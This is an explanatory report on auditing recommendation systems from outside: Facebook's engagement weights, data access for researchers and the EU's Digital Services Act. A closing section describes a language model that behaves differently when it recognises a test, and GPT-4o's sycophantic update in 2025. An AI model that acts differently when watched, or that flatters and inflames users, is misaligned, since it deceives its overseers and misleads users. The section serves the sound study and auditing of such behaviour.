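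Facebook's data scientists had better evidence about angry reactions than outsiders, who could count the reactions on public pages but didn't have Facebook's own labels for misinformation and toxicity. In 2019 the data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, toxic political posts, and political and health misinformation, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

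These findings all support the outsiders' conclusion about the direction of the effect, but the Wall Street Journal, the Post and CNN gave no figure for how much angry content people saw before and after January 2018. The closest evidence in Hagey and Horwitz is a series of user surveys from the summer of 2018, in which many people said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The 2020 experiment is still a better measurement of content. In it, the ranked feed contained about 1.75 times as much uncivil content as a newest-first feed.

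On posts by members of Congress, the angry share of public reactions peaked in late 2017, and "love" overtook "angry" in late 2018, according to Pew Research Center's *‘Love’ reaction steadily overcomes ‘anger’ as response to lawmakers’ posts on Facebook* (2020). Anyone who expected the MSI change to keep pushing the angry share up through 2018 would have been wrong. However, these shares don't measure what people saw, and events in Congress affected them too.

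### Reshares, comments and downstream MSI

Facebook's researchers worried more about reshares than about the angry button. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote in memos quoted by Hagey and Horwitz.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. If Ben reshares a rumour posted by his friend Anna, Ben's friend Carla may see it while knowing nothing about Anna and having little basis for deciding whether to trust her. The data scientist wrote that political operatives and publishers had told Facebook they relied more on negativity because recent changes favoured reshares. The operatives and publishers had therefore identified one of the components that Facebook's staff blamed, but the two accounts aren't independent,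 because the staff had learned of the problem partly from them.

Downstream MSI was much harder to discover from outside because it depended on what people further along a chain of reshares would do, not the viewer. Suppose Carla and Dana have identical tastes, but Carla's friends often argue about politics. A quarrelsome post could rank higher for Carla even though she is no more likely than Dana to comment on it. An auditor couldn't explain the difference even with perfect records of Carla's own behaviour, because it comes from how her friends would respond if she reshared the post.

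Facebook reduced this part of the score for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the leaked documents, announces a test that would go further in countries where staff feared violence. It excluded the United States and was to last a month, with 3% of users divided among three changes and another 1% as a control group:

- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
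- demoting reshares at a depth of two or more
- removing the downstream score for shares from all posts, not just civic and health ones

The employees who planned the test already credited the first two changes with "proven effects" on both misinformation and inflammatory content. For downstream MSI, they listed proven effects on misinformation only. The document is therefore stronger evidence that long reshare chains helped inflammatory posts spread than that downstream MSI did.

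A colleague asked whether the evidence on reshare depth applied outside the United States, because the linked data seemed to cover only that country. Another employee replied that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen less inflammatory content as a result.

Comments are a likely cause too, but the published internal evidence about them is mostly about incentives and includes no experiment that changed only their weight. Merrill and Oremus report that until the changes of late 2020, a comment containing only "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. A page could therefore earn a lot of points by starting a quarrel or by asking its followers to type "yes". An auditor who found that Facebook was promoting posts with many comments would have been right about the signal but couldn't have assumed that all those posts were provocative.

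### Scores that were too high to demote

The average post had a score of a few hundred, according to the documents Merrill and Oremus describe. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion.

This defeated some of Facebook's own safety measures. If its software classified a post as harmful, Facebook could cut the post's score in half. That might lower an ordinary post from 400 to 200, enough to push it far down most feeds. But a post with a billion points would still have 500 million, and Facebook would have had to halve its score 22 times to get it below 300. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

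No outsider could have inferred from the feed that Facebook had tried and failed to demote some posts, because those posts appeared at the top alongside posts it had never tried to demote. An auditor who found harmful posts there might have concluded that Facebook didn't mind them, when its penalty had failed to push them down. To tell the difference, the auditor would have needed a list of the posts Facebook had tried to demote, with their scores before and after the penalty.

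Outsiders also didn't know about some of the largest weights. Facebook wanted people to stream live video, so it gave live video a weight of up to 600. An internal document linked this weight to "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos". After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook capped the weight at 60. An auditor who tried to explain the feed using only likes, reactions, comments and reshares would have wrongly credited those signals with some of live video's success.

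### Close connections and less reliable news

One internal finding fits poorly with Shaw's account. According to a memo described by Hagey and Horwitz, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. The Journal reports that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed these benefits. Shaw instead blames the closeness of the connections, arguing that the 2018 update made the network more like-minded and that this helped less reliable outlets and more divisive articles.

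Both findings can be true, partly because they make different comparisons. The memo compares close and distant connections, while Shaw compares the network before and after the update. With invented numbers:

| | Views from close connections | Unreliable share of these | Views from distant connections | Unreliable share of these | Unreliable share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50 | 10% | 50 | 20% | 15% |
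| After, if people share as before | 80 | 10% | 20 | 20% | 12% |
| After, if everyone shares more unreliable news | 80 | 15% | 20 | 25% | 17% |

In every row, close connections are the more reliable source, as in Facebook's memo. If nothing else changes, seeing more of their posts makes the feed more reliable. For the overall proportion of unreliable news to rise, something must also make people share more of it.

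Shaw's proposed explanation is a model in which people who share news care about their reputation. In a more like-minded network they expect more applause and less scrutiny, so they share partisan and unreliable articles more freely. Facebook's researchers had the simpler explanation that the same update rewarded reshares and comments. Either could produce the result in the last row of the table. The second seems more likely to account for most of it, because Facebook's staff saw harmful content fall when they changed how the feed treated reshares. Nobody has tested Shaw's explanation separately from the rest of the update.

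Closeness also means different things in the two sources. Shaw measures political distance, and a sister with opposite politics is socially close but politically distant. Even a Facebook "friend" may be almost a stranger. In an internal presentation from May 2018, released by Cameron and colleagues, an employee argued that ranking had left almost no downside to adding friends you don't care about, since the feed rarely shows their posts, and that this let bad content spread farther.

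In a long reshare chain, a rumour can pass between close friends at every step and still reach people who have no connection with its source, so a post isn't trustworthy just because a trusted friend was the last to share it. A later study of the 2020 election found that a minority of users set off person-to-person sharing that exposed millions of others to misinformation, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*.

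Shaw's paper isn't fully independent of the leak, because he cites the Journal's story for his description of the update. His measurements come from separate data, but his reason for linking them to closeness comes partly from the leaked documents.

### How many points angry reactions supplied

A 2020 document gives weekly totals for all of Facebook: 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. These totals allow an estimate of how much the angry reaction contributed to the points from these three buttons, both at the original weight of five and at the weight of one and a half that Facebook adopted in 2020.

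| Reaction | Clicks per week | Points at 5 per reaction | Share | Points at 1.5 per reaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 63 billion | 63 billion | 52.4% | 63 billion | 78.6% |
| Love | 11 billion | 55 billion | 45.8% | 16.5 billion | 20.6% |
| Angry | 0.429 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.8% | 0.6 billion | 0.8% |

Even at five points each, angry reactions supplied less than 2% of the total. Including comments and the other reactions would make their share smaller. The first calculation applies the weight of five, which Facebook had abandoned by 2020, to later totals, but the angry share in earlier years would have to have been many times higher to change the conclusion.

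The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, made this objection on the day the Post's article appeared. It said people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry" (the totals give 26 times), so the influence of "love" was "far greater". It also defended the extra weight for emoji reactions, arguing that a less common reaction is a stronger sign of interest than a like. Wolfe (2021), in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, quoted a tweet that called "love" about 25 times as important as "anger" in deciding what people saw.

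The objection is right about the platform as a whole, and it shows that angry reactions didn't determine the order of most posts. But love and angry reactions don't cancel out, because people give them to different posts. Angry reactions can still determine which of two political posts ranks higher, even if wedding and baby photos get billions of love reactions.

Angry reactions were much more common on political posts. Pew Research Center found that in July 2020, out of every 100 reactions to posts by members of Congress, roughly 75 were likes, 8 were "love" and 6 were "angry". With likes worth one point and emoji reactions worth five, these would earn 75, 40 and 30 points. Angry reactions would supply 21% of the points from the three buttons, about 12 times their share on the whole platform. If emoji reactions were worth only one and a half points, angry reactions would still supply 9%.

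The share could be higher still for individual posts. A post with 600 likes, 20 "love" reactions and 380 angry ones would earn 2,600 points, 1,900 of them from anger. So angry reactions could have added a great deal to the scores of posts that people argue about, even if they added little on average.

The same figures show why samples of news and political pages, such as Rathje and colleagues', give a misleading picture of Facebook. Across the platform there were 26 "love" reactions for every angry one, but on lawmakers' posts there were only 1.3. Even if every angry reaction on Facebook had gone to posts like these, at the July rate of 6% such posts would have received less than a tenth of all reactions. The angry reactions were actually spread more widely, so the true share must have been lower.

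NewsWhip had come much closer in 2019, when it found that angry reactions made up less than 1% of reactions to the most popular posts. The figure in the three platform totals is 0.6%. An outsider who knew NewsWhip's figure could therefore have rejected the strongest claims about the angry button two years before the leak.

### What happened when Facebook set the weight to zero

After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to a document described by Merrill and Oremus, the change did not affect users' level of activity.

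Facebook changed the system and looked at the result, which is better evidence about mechanism than any correlation. The result suggests that the angry reaction was helping harmful posts, even though it supplied under 1% of the points from the three buttons by then. That small share was apparently enough because angry reactions were more common on those posts.

However, Facebook raised "love" and "sad" to two points at the same time, and also stopped counting single-character comments. The Post doesn't explain how the data scientists separated these changes, if they did, or report how large the reductions were. A fall of either 1% or 30% would fit the description, and Facebook had enough users to detect very small effects. The listed results concern misinformation and disturbing material, so we don't know whether people also saw fewer political attacks.

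The test also started from a weight of one and a half. Removing the original five points would presumably have had a larger effect, but nobody seems to have tried it. The extra weight may still have increased activity in 2017, when the reactions were fairly new and Facebook often used high weights to get people to adopt new features.

Facebook's interpretation of the angry reaction was doubtful from the start, because people click it both when they share a poster's anger and when they object to the post. Mark Zuckerberg once publicly suggested using it to express dislike, even though a click would lead Facebook to show the user more posts of that kind. Later research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends.

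The decision could probably have come earlier. A staff member had warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague had replied, "It's possible." Others had reasons for caution. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry. The documents therefore show both a real disagreement about values and a company that was slow to give up engagement.

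### Facebook's replies

Six months before the first stories, Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, wrote that its systems "are not designed to reward provocative content", as The Independent reported. That may fairly describe what Facebook intended, but by then its researchers had been warning for more than two years that the feed did reward such content.

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) responded to the Journal's series by accusing the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" and denying that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so a company can reject an idea without ignoring the problem. This is a reasonable warning against reading too much into any single proposal. But Clegg responded to the Journal's vaccine story by citing a fall of about 50% in vaccine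 hesitancy among American users since January, and he gave no comparable figure for the effects of MSI.

Facebook also responded to an interview with Haugen on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Next TV's *Facebook Calls '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Piece 'Misleading'* quotes the company as saying that the goal of the MSI change "is in the name", which again concerns intent. CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"* includes the company's statement that "to suggest we encourage bad content and do nothing is just not true". The documents do contradict the charge that it did nothing. Staff changed the weights several times, demoted posts with disproportionately many angry reactions from April 2019, and reduced downstream MSI for two categories of content.

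The most informative reply came from Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw the feed's ranking. Facebook had announced in August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that the company felt the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He accepted the outsiders' main point about mechanism, though he didn't concede that Facebook had divided the world or that the 2018 change was a mistake overall. His statement also came from the person responsible for the system, unlike an anonymous internal memo.

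### How far to trust leaked documents

Leaked documents are a poor standard for checking outside findings, partly because somebody chose them. Cameron and colleagues put Haugen's collection at more than 1,300 documents. She had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, and employees whose job is to find harm write mostly about harm, so her files probably contain more about the feed's failures than its successes. Reporters then picked out the most newsworthy files. New America's *Meta's Missteps* notes that many details about hate speech and misinformation remained unreported.

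Readers also can't easily judge how seriously to take a particular document. A former integrity employee told Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that most of the papers were posts and comment threads from an internal version of Facebook. Anyone could contribute, including people who knew little about the subject and had no part in the decision being discussed. Because the released copies leave out most names and job titles, readers often can't tell whether a writer knew the subject or was involved in the decision.

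An auditor should therefore give more weight to a launch announcement or an experiment report than to a remark in a comment thread. For example, the September 2020 change in weights is well established because staff announced it and Facebook later confirmed that the angry weight was still zero. The comment "Scary thought: civic demotions not working" is one employee's reaction, and we can't infer from it alone how many demotions failed.

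Retellings add further errors. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained, with some justification, that the Post's headline and graphic could make readers think only anger earned five points. Will Oremus, one of the Post's reporters, said the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions become the status quo. But Techdirt's own corrected version said Facebook cut only the angry reaction's weight in 2018, whereas the Post had reported the same cut for every reaction.

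Reports on the MSI change appear to disagree about how it affected time spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, citing memos about tests from August 2018. Metz, citing a note from November 2019, writes that people spent more time looking at their feeds. Facebook's *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020) agrees with Hagey and Horwitz and puts the fall at 50 million hours a day. People may have watched less video elsewhere on Facebook while spending longer in the feed, or the tests and the later note may have used different comparisons. Someone who checked an outside prediction against only one of these accounts could judge it right or wrong depending on which one they read.

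The most serious gap for an audit is the missing effect sizes. The *Big Levers* announcement is typical. It refers to "proven effects" several times, but it contains no estimates, and the evidence is behind internal links. A reader learns which changes Facebook's staff thought were effective but can't tell whether any of them would have removed a tenth of the inflammatory posts in a feed or half of them.

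Anyone can now search the files for better evidence. The log on Gizmodo's directory, last updated in June 2023, records about 180 documents, or roughly one in seven of those Haugen shared. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab has a larger collection of more than 800 documents in about 20,000 images. It opened to the public on 18 October 2023, and anyone with a free account can search it, according to The Journalist's Resource's *FBarchive* (2023). The archive leaves the names of senior executives visible and includes a glossary of Facebook's internal terms.

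A researcher could start filling the gaps in the table with three documents in Gizmodo's directory. *Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout* covers an experiment on how users responded after Facebook adjusted MSI in mid-2018. *Max Reshare Depth Experiment* reports the results of a test on reshares. *Use of Love and Angry Emojis to Political Posts* may provide Facebook's own figures to replace the estimate based on lawmakers' posts.

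## Getting the data: forms of access to platforms

Auditors can't plan around leaks, so they normally work with what they can collect themselves, what a company agrees to give them, or what the law requires it to hand over. Each of these is a form of access, meaning the data, controls and documents an auditor may use and the conditions on their use. The conditions matter because the company under audit can usually end the access.

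### Public posts and their counts

The cheapest form of access is a searchable collection of public posts with their likes, comments and shares. Rathje and colleagues took the Facebook posts for their out-group study from CrowdTangle and the tweets from Twitter's data service. Twitter ended free academic use of that service in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, so nobody could now repeat the study from the same sources. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the data available.

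Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which approved researchers can search. It gives a post's views as well as its reactions, so researchers can separate exposure from people's willingness to react. But the totals don't show who saw the post, how high it was in their feeds or what they would have seen instead. The data can suggest the direction of an effect. If researchers also have a dated ranking change and a control group, the data can support that direction fairly well, but they can't identify the mechanism or the intent behind it.

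The Library is also incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit of it and of TikTok's equivalent. The researchers ran fake accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, saved every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed them, and then requested the same posts through the official tools. Meta's tool covers only accounts above a certain number of followers, and this rule alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. Some 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

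Losses like these can distort an auditor's estimate of how much outrage a feed contains. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts in a feed are political attacks. If 40% of the attacks and 20% of the other posts disappear before the auditor collects them, 60 attacks and 720 other posts remain. The auditor would then measure the attacks' share of the feed as 7.7% instead of 10%.

The tools also leave out much of the information that comes with each post. TikTok sends 186 fields to a user's browser and 32 to researchers, while Instagram sends 236 to the browser and 100 to researchers. The missing fields include moderation labels and signs that the platform has demoted a post, which an auditor would particularly want. Meta limits researchers to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a few viral posts can use these up.

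The 49.35% comes from fake accounts looking at recommended posts, so it may not hold for ordinary users. The gap between the two could well be larger on Facebook, where much of the feed is friends' posts that were never public.

### Panels and browser extensions

An auditor can find out what people saw on a platform by asking them to record it. The news organisation The Markup did this with Citizen Browser, a paid panel of about 1,000 Facebook users across the United States whose feeds it monitored with its own software. The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook’s Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* uses data from 58 panelists in Georgia, where two Senate seats went to a runoff in January 2021. Facebook had banned political advertising around the November election and lifted the ban in Georgia on 16 December. Before then, the links in election posts led mostly to news sites. Afterwards, just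 over a third of the most commonly linked sites belonged to partisan campaigns that were buying ads.

This is convincing evidence about a simple change, because campaigns can't advertise during a ban. It is weak evidence of how Facebook ranked ordinary posts. Facebook's spokesman replied that people see more political content as election day approaches, and a panel without a control group can't rule that out as part of the explanation. The panel was also small and unbalanced. About 60% of the Georgia panelists had voted for Biden, who won 49.5% of the state's vote, and 20 of the 54 who sent enough data saw no election posts.

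Larger panels, such as those in the browser-extension studies of Twitter and X, can establish the direction and size of an effect for the people they record, provided that they also collect an alternative feed. They provide weaker evidence about mechanism and can't show intent. Browser extensions also miss whatever people see in the phone app.

The company can't switch off a panel as it can a data service, but it can block the software or threaten its makers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, write that X has sued researchers aggressively and that Facebook threatened the German research group AlgorithmWatch in 2021. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers had been using a browser add-on to record their Instagram feeds, and the group ended the project. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension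 collected political ads from volunteers. Facebook cited users' privacy. That argument has some merit, because a volunteer's feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part, but a company can also use it to stop a study it dislikes.

### Data and experiments that need the company's help

A company can provide figures that no panel could match. Through Social Science One, the programme that supplied Shaw's data, Facebook gave academics view and share counts for millions of links.

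In September 2021 the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that the American figures in the dataset Facebook had given researchers left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, about half of Facebook's users in the country. Researchers had been using the data for well over a year. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had found the error when he compared the dataset with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published in August and saw that they didn't match. He could find it only because Facebook had released this second set of figures.

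Suppose political news makes up 20% of the links that politically minded users see and 5% of the links that everyone else sees. If the two groups are the same size and see the same number of links, the true figure for the country is 12.5%, but the dataset, which leaves out everyone else, would give 20%.

The error affected any study that treated the American totals as representative of the whole country. *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess and colleagues, 2021), for example, used the American data to compare how often people saw credible and unreliable news. Shaw's main comparison is less affected because his five groups include only people with a political leaning, and the missing users would not have belonged to any of them. The error did not affect studies of other countries.

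A joint experiment can reveal more because the company changes the feed itself. The 2020 election study could measure the direction and size of effects on Facebook's actual users, but its newest-first feed couldn't isolate a mechanism. Facebook staff had planned tests that removed only the downstream score for shares, and an outsider with that kind of control could test a mechanism properly. But the company decides whether to run another experiment, and outsiders may not know what else it is changing, as the dispute over its emergency election measures showed.

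### Published code and official inspections

Published code, such as X's, helps explain the mechanism. It doesn't show what people saw, so it can't establish direction or magnitude without the live predictions. The company can also stop updating the published code or run a different version.

Regulators can demand access that other auditors have to request. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest services. According to its enforcement list, in January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents for an investigation, demanded information and requested access to X's APIs, the interfaces through which software can query a service. A year later it announced an investigation of X's recommender systems, and as of 6 November 2026 the list showed no findings from that investigation.

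An inspection like this could cover all four claims, including intent, because the regulator can read what designers wrote at the time. The public may have to wait for the results, though. The Commission marked its 2025 decision against X as sensitive. Marsh and Seiling recount that outsiders could read it in January 2026 only because a US House committee had obtained a copy by subpoena and published it with inconsistent redactions. The Commission has since published the decision.

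### Who can use Article 40, and for what

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal claim to data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As of November 2026, the Commission listed 28 such services, including Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and, since August, ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine. The article provides two routes to this data.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, and researchers apply to the company directly. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data, and studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate. Marsh and Seiling report that the Commission has settled several disputes about this route in researchers' favour. Researchers don't need to belong to a university or live in the EU, and the company can't charge them. The Commission also rejected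 X's argument that research must be directly and exclusively about the EU. A study of what European parties gained by attacking opponents should therefore qualify, but a study of Congress alone probably would not.

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for it on 2 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, and the route opened at the end of October. Applicants need a research organisation behind them and must first consider whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. (Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish media regulator.)

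Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but it only gives an opinion, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For 17 of the 28 services on the Commission's list, including Facebook, X and TikTok, that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because supplying them would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Platforms are likely to object on trade secret grounds to requests for ranking weights.

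An auditor could in principle use this route to ask for exposure data or the results of a company's internal experiments, but would first have to know that they exist. In 2019 no outsider could have asked for Facebook's downstream MSI scores, because no outsider had heard of them. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but these are still superficial, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

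### The first applications and fines

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Their team wanted to study how paid political content had spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for some public posts that TikTok's research tool failed to deliver, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

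In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their data access application failed on five of seven criteria. They had not justified the data and time periods well enough, or shown that their security was adequate. They also failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at two universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied before much of the official guidance existed. They advise others to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

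The applicants accept much of the blame for being refused, and one refusal doesn't show that the route is closed. But the overall record in 2026 was still poor. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained any data by then, an official told MLex in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Bruns's notes from mid-September still recorded no approvals.

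The public-data route has produced more enforcement. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. X had been required to give researchers access to public data since 28 August 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). Marsh and Seiling explain the fine in their account of the decision. For the first five months X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. Three employees handled applications part time, and X's terms forbade researchers to scrape the data (copy pages automatically). But X sold much the same data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it is hard to believe the data were too sensitive for academics.

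X has since promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months from July 2026, followed by an outside audit. The board of national coordinators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X has promised only "appropriate volumes of data", which nobody has defined, and that X can still block scrapers by technical means after dropping the ban from its terms. They want the auditor to compare what X gives researchers with what users see, as they did for Instagram and TikTok, which would be a far better test than checking that an application form exists.

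In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to data. On 30 November 2026 it accepted binding commitments from Meta, but these concern how users report illegal content and appeal against removals. The findings on researcher access remain unresolved, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also fined Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million in 2026, but over product safety, as PPC Land notes. X is therefore the only platform fined so far for obstructing research.

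### Which access supports which claim

| Form of access | Direction | Mechanism | Magnitude | Intent | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts and counts | Weakly; better with a dated change and controls | Suggests candidates | No | No | The company |
| Panels and extensions | Yes, with an alternative feed | Sometimes, if one signal changes | Yes, for the people recorded | No | The company, by blocking or legal threats |
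| Datasets from the company | Yes, if complete and with a baseline | Sometimes, with a dated change | Yes, on the same conditions | No | The company |
| Joint experiments | Yes | Yes, if only one component changes | Yes, for that period | No | The company |
| Published code | No | Shows the components and perhaps their weights | No | Weakly | The company |
| Non-public data under Article 40(4) | Possible, but untried | Possible, but untried | Possible, but untried | Only if internal documents are included | The regulator |
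| Inspection by a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, with experimental results | Yes | The regulator or a court |

Combining two forms of access can be more useful than getting deeper access of one kind. Researchers studying X needed both its code, which suggested replies as a mechanism, and browser extensions, which showed what people received.

### Safeguards for any form of access

Exposure data is the most useful data to request through any form of access, preferably with the posts that were available to each user but ranked too low to be seen. The privacy objection is stronger here than for public posts, because a list of everything someone saw can reveal their politics or health. That risk justifies making auditors work on a secure system that releases only totals, but it doesn't justify denying them the data altogether.

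Outside auditors also need a log of ranking changes. Talaga and colleagues had to compile their own from announcements, which often omit the dates and the number of users affected. A proper log would give the component changed, the countries affected and the percentage of users at each stage of the rollout, and would include emergency measures.

A randomised holdout is a small group of users, chosen by chance, whose feed keeps the old ranking after a change. Facebook used holdouts internally, and they cost little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

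n = 16 × s² / d²

users, where s is the standard deviation between users. Suppose the hostile share of people's feeds varies with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and an auditor wants to detect a change of 0.3 points. Each group then needs 16 × 36 / 0.09 = 6,400 people. Two such groups would be about 0.005% of Facebook's 259 million monthly users in the EU. A panel with 400 people in each group could reliably detect only a change of 1.2 points or more, so it could miss the effect of a modest change in one weight. Like other feed experiments, a holdout can't measure the effect of publishers adapting to the new ranking.

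Someone independent should also check the data a company supplies. If volunteers record their own use, a trusted intermediary can test whether the company's dataset includes them. When a dataset omits half of all users at random, the chance that it includes all ten of ten volunteers is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But Facebook's dataset omitted users without political leanings, who are probably less likely to volunteer for political research. If only a fifth of volunteers belonged to the missing group, a check with ten volunteers would miss the problem 11% of the time, and it would take 21 volunteers to bring that below 1%. The check takes little effort, but it works only if the volunteers include people who don't care about politics.

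Finally, auditors need to be free to publish results the company dislikes. A contract could give the company a fixed period to check a draft for personal data and security risks, but no power over the conclusions. The threat of losing access can also put pressure on auditors. Even under Article 40(4), a regulator can withdraw access at any time, as the law firm Matheson points out, so the permitted grounds should be narrow and known in advance. Goanta and Iamnitchi raise a harder problem. Researchers who receive non-public data can't share them outside their team, so other scientists can't reproduce the results. A regulator could address this by giving a second team access to the same data and the right to publish its disagreements.

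## Auditing the objectives of language models from outside

Most of the steps for auditing a feed also work for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. An auditor can make the same four kinds of claim, about direction, mechanism, magnitude and intent. But companies don't shape a chatbot's answers the way they shape a feed, so some of the methods have to change.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed

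A feed chooses among posts that already exist, so an auditor can compare its choices with a newest-first list. A language model writes new answers instead of choosing from existing ones, so the auditor needs another baseline, such as an earlier version of the model or a published description of how it should behave.

The objective also acts at a different time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Staff first train a model on examples of ideal responses. They then give it prompts, rate its responses with several reward signals, and adjust the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. The signals cover matters such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In simplified form:

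reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × safety + w₄ × users' approval + …

OpenAI's reward resembles Facebook's score, but Facebook applied its weights every time it sorted a feed, so setting one to zero took effect at once. OpenAI applies the reward during training, so deleting a signal afterwards doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. To undo the signal's effect, the company has to retrain the model or go back to an older one. The model may also have learned something other than what the reward was supposed to teach. An auditor therefore has to investigate both the objective the developers used in training and the one the model acquired, and the same answers from the model can fit many versions of either.

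Companies can also replace a model without telling anyone. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. In the last week of April 2025, a user could have talked to the old version, a new version, the new version with a different system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model), and then the old version again. An auditor who pooled that week's answers would have mixed four conditions.

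A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of ordinary conversations but in only 10% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of an auditor's prompts, the auditor will measure 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. If the next version flatters just as often but recognises 90% of the prompts, the measured rate falls to 12%, and the auditor wrongly reports an improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough. An auditor can check for this by rewriting the prompts to resemble real conversations and seeing whether the results change.

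Auditors of a chatbot have one advantage over auditors of Facebook's feed. They can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation, whereas a Facebook user who has already seen a feed can't be expected to react to it afresh.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become obsequious. OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

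Outsiders' findings can be marked in the same way as those about Facebook:

| Claim | What outsiders had | What OpenAI later reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Their own conversations before and after the update | The model was "noticeably more sycophantic" | Right, within days |
| Mechanism | Guesses | Several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings | Outsiders couldn't check their guesses |
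| Magnitude | Individual examples | No figure | Unknown |

The direction of the change was easier to see than on Facebook because regular users had asked the old version many questions and knew roughly how it answered. OpenAI also confirmed the complaints almost immediately, while Facebook's critics waited more than three years for the leak.

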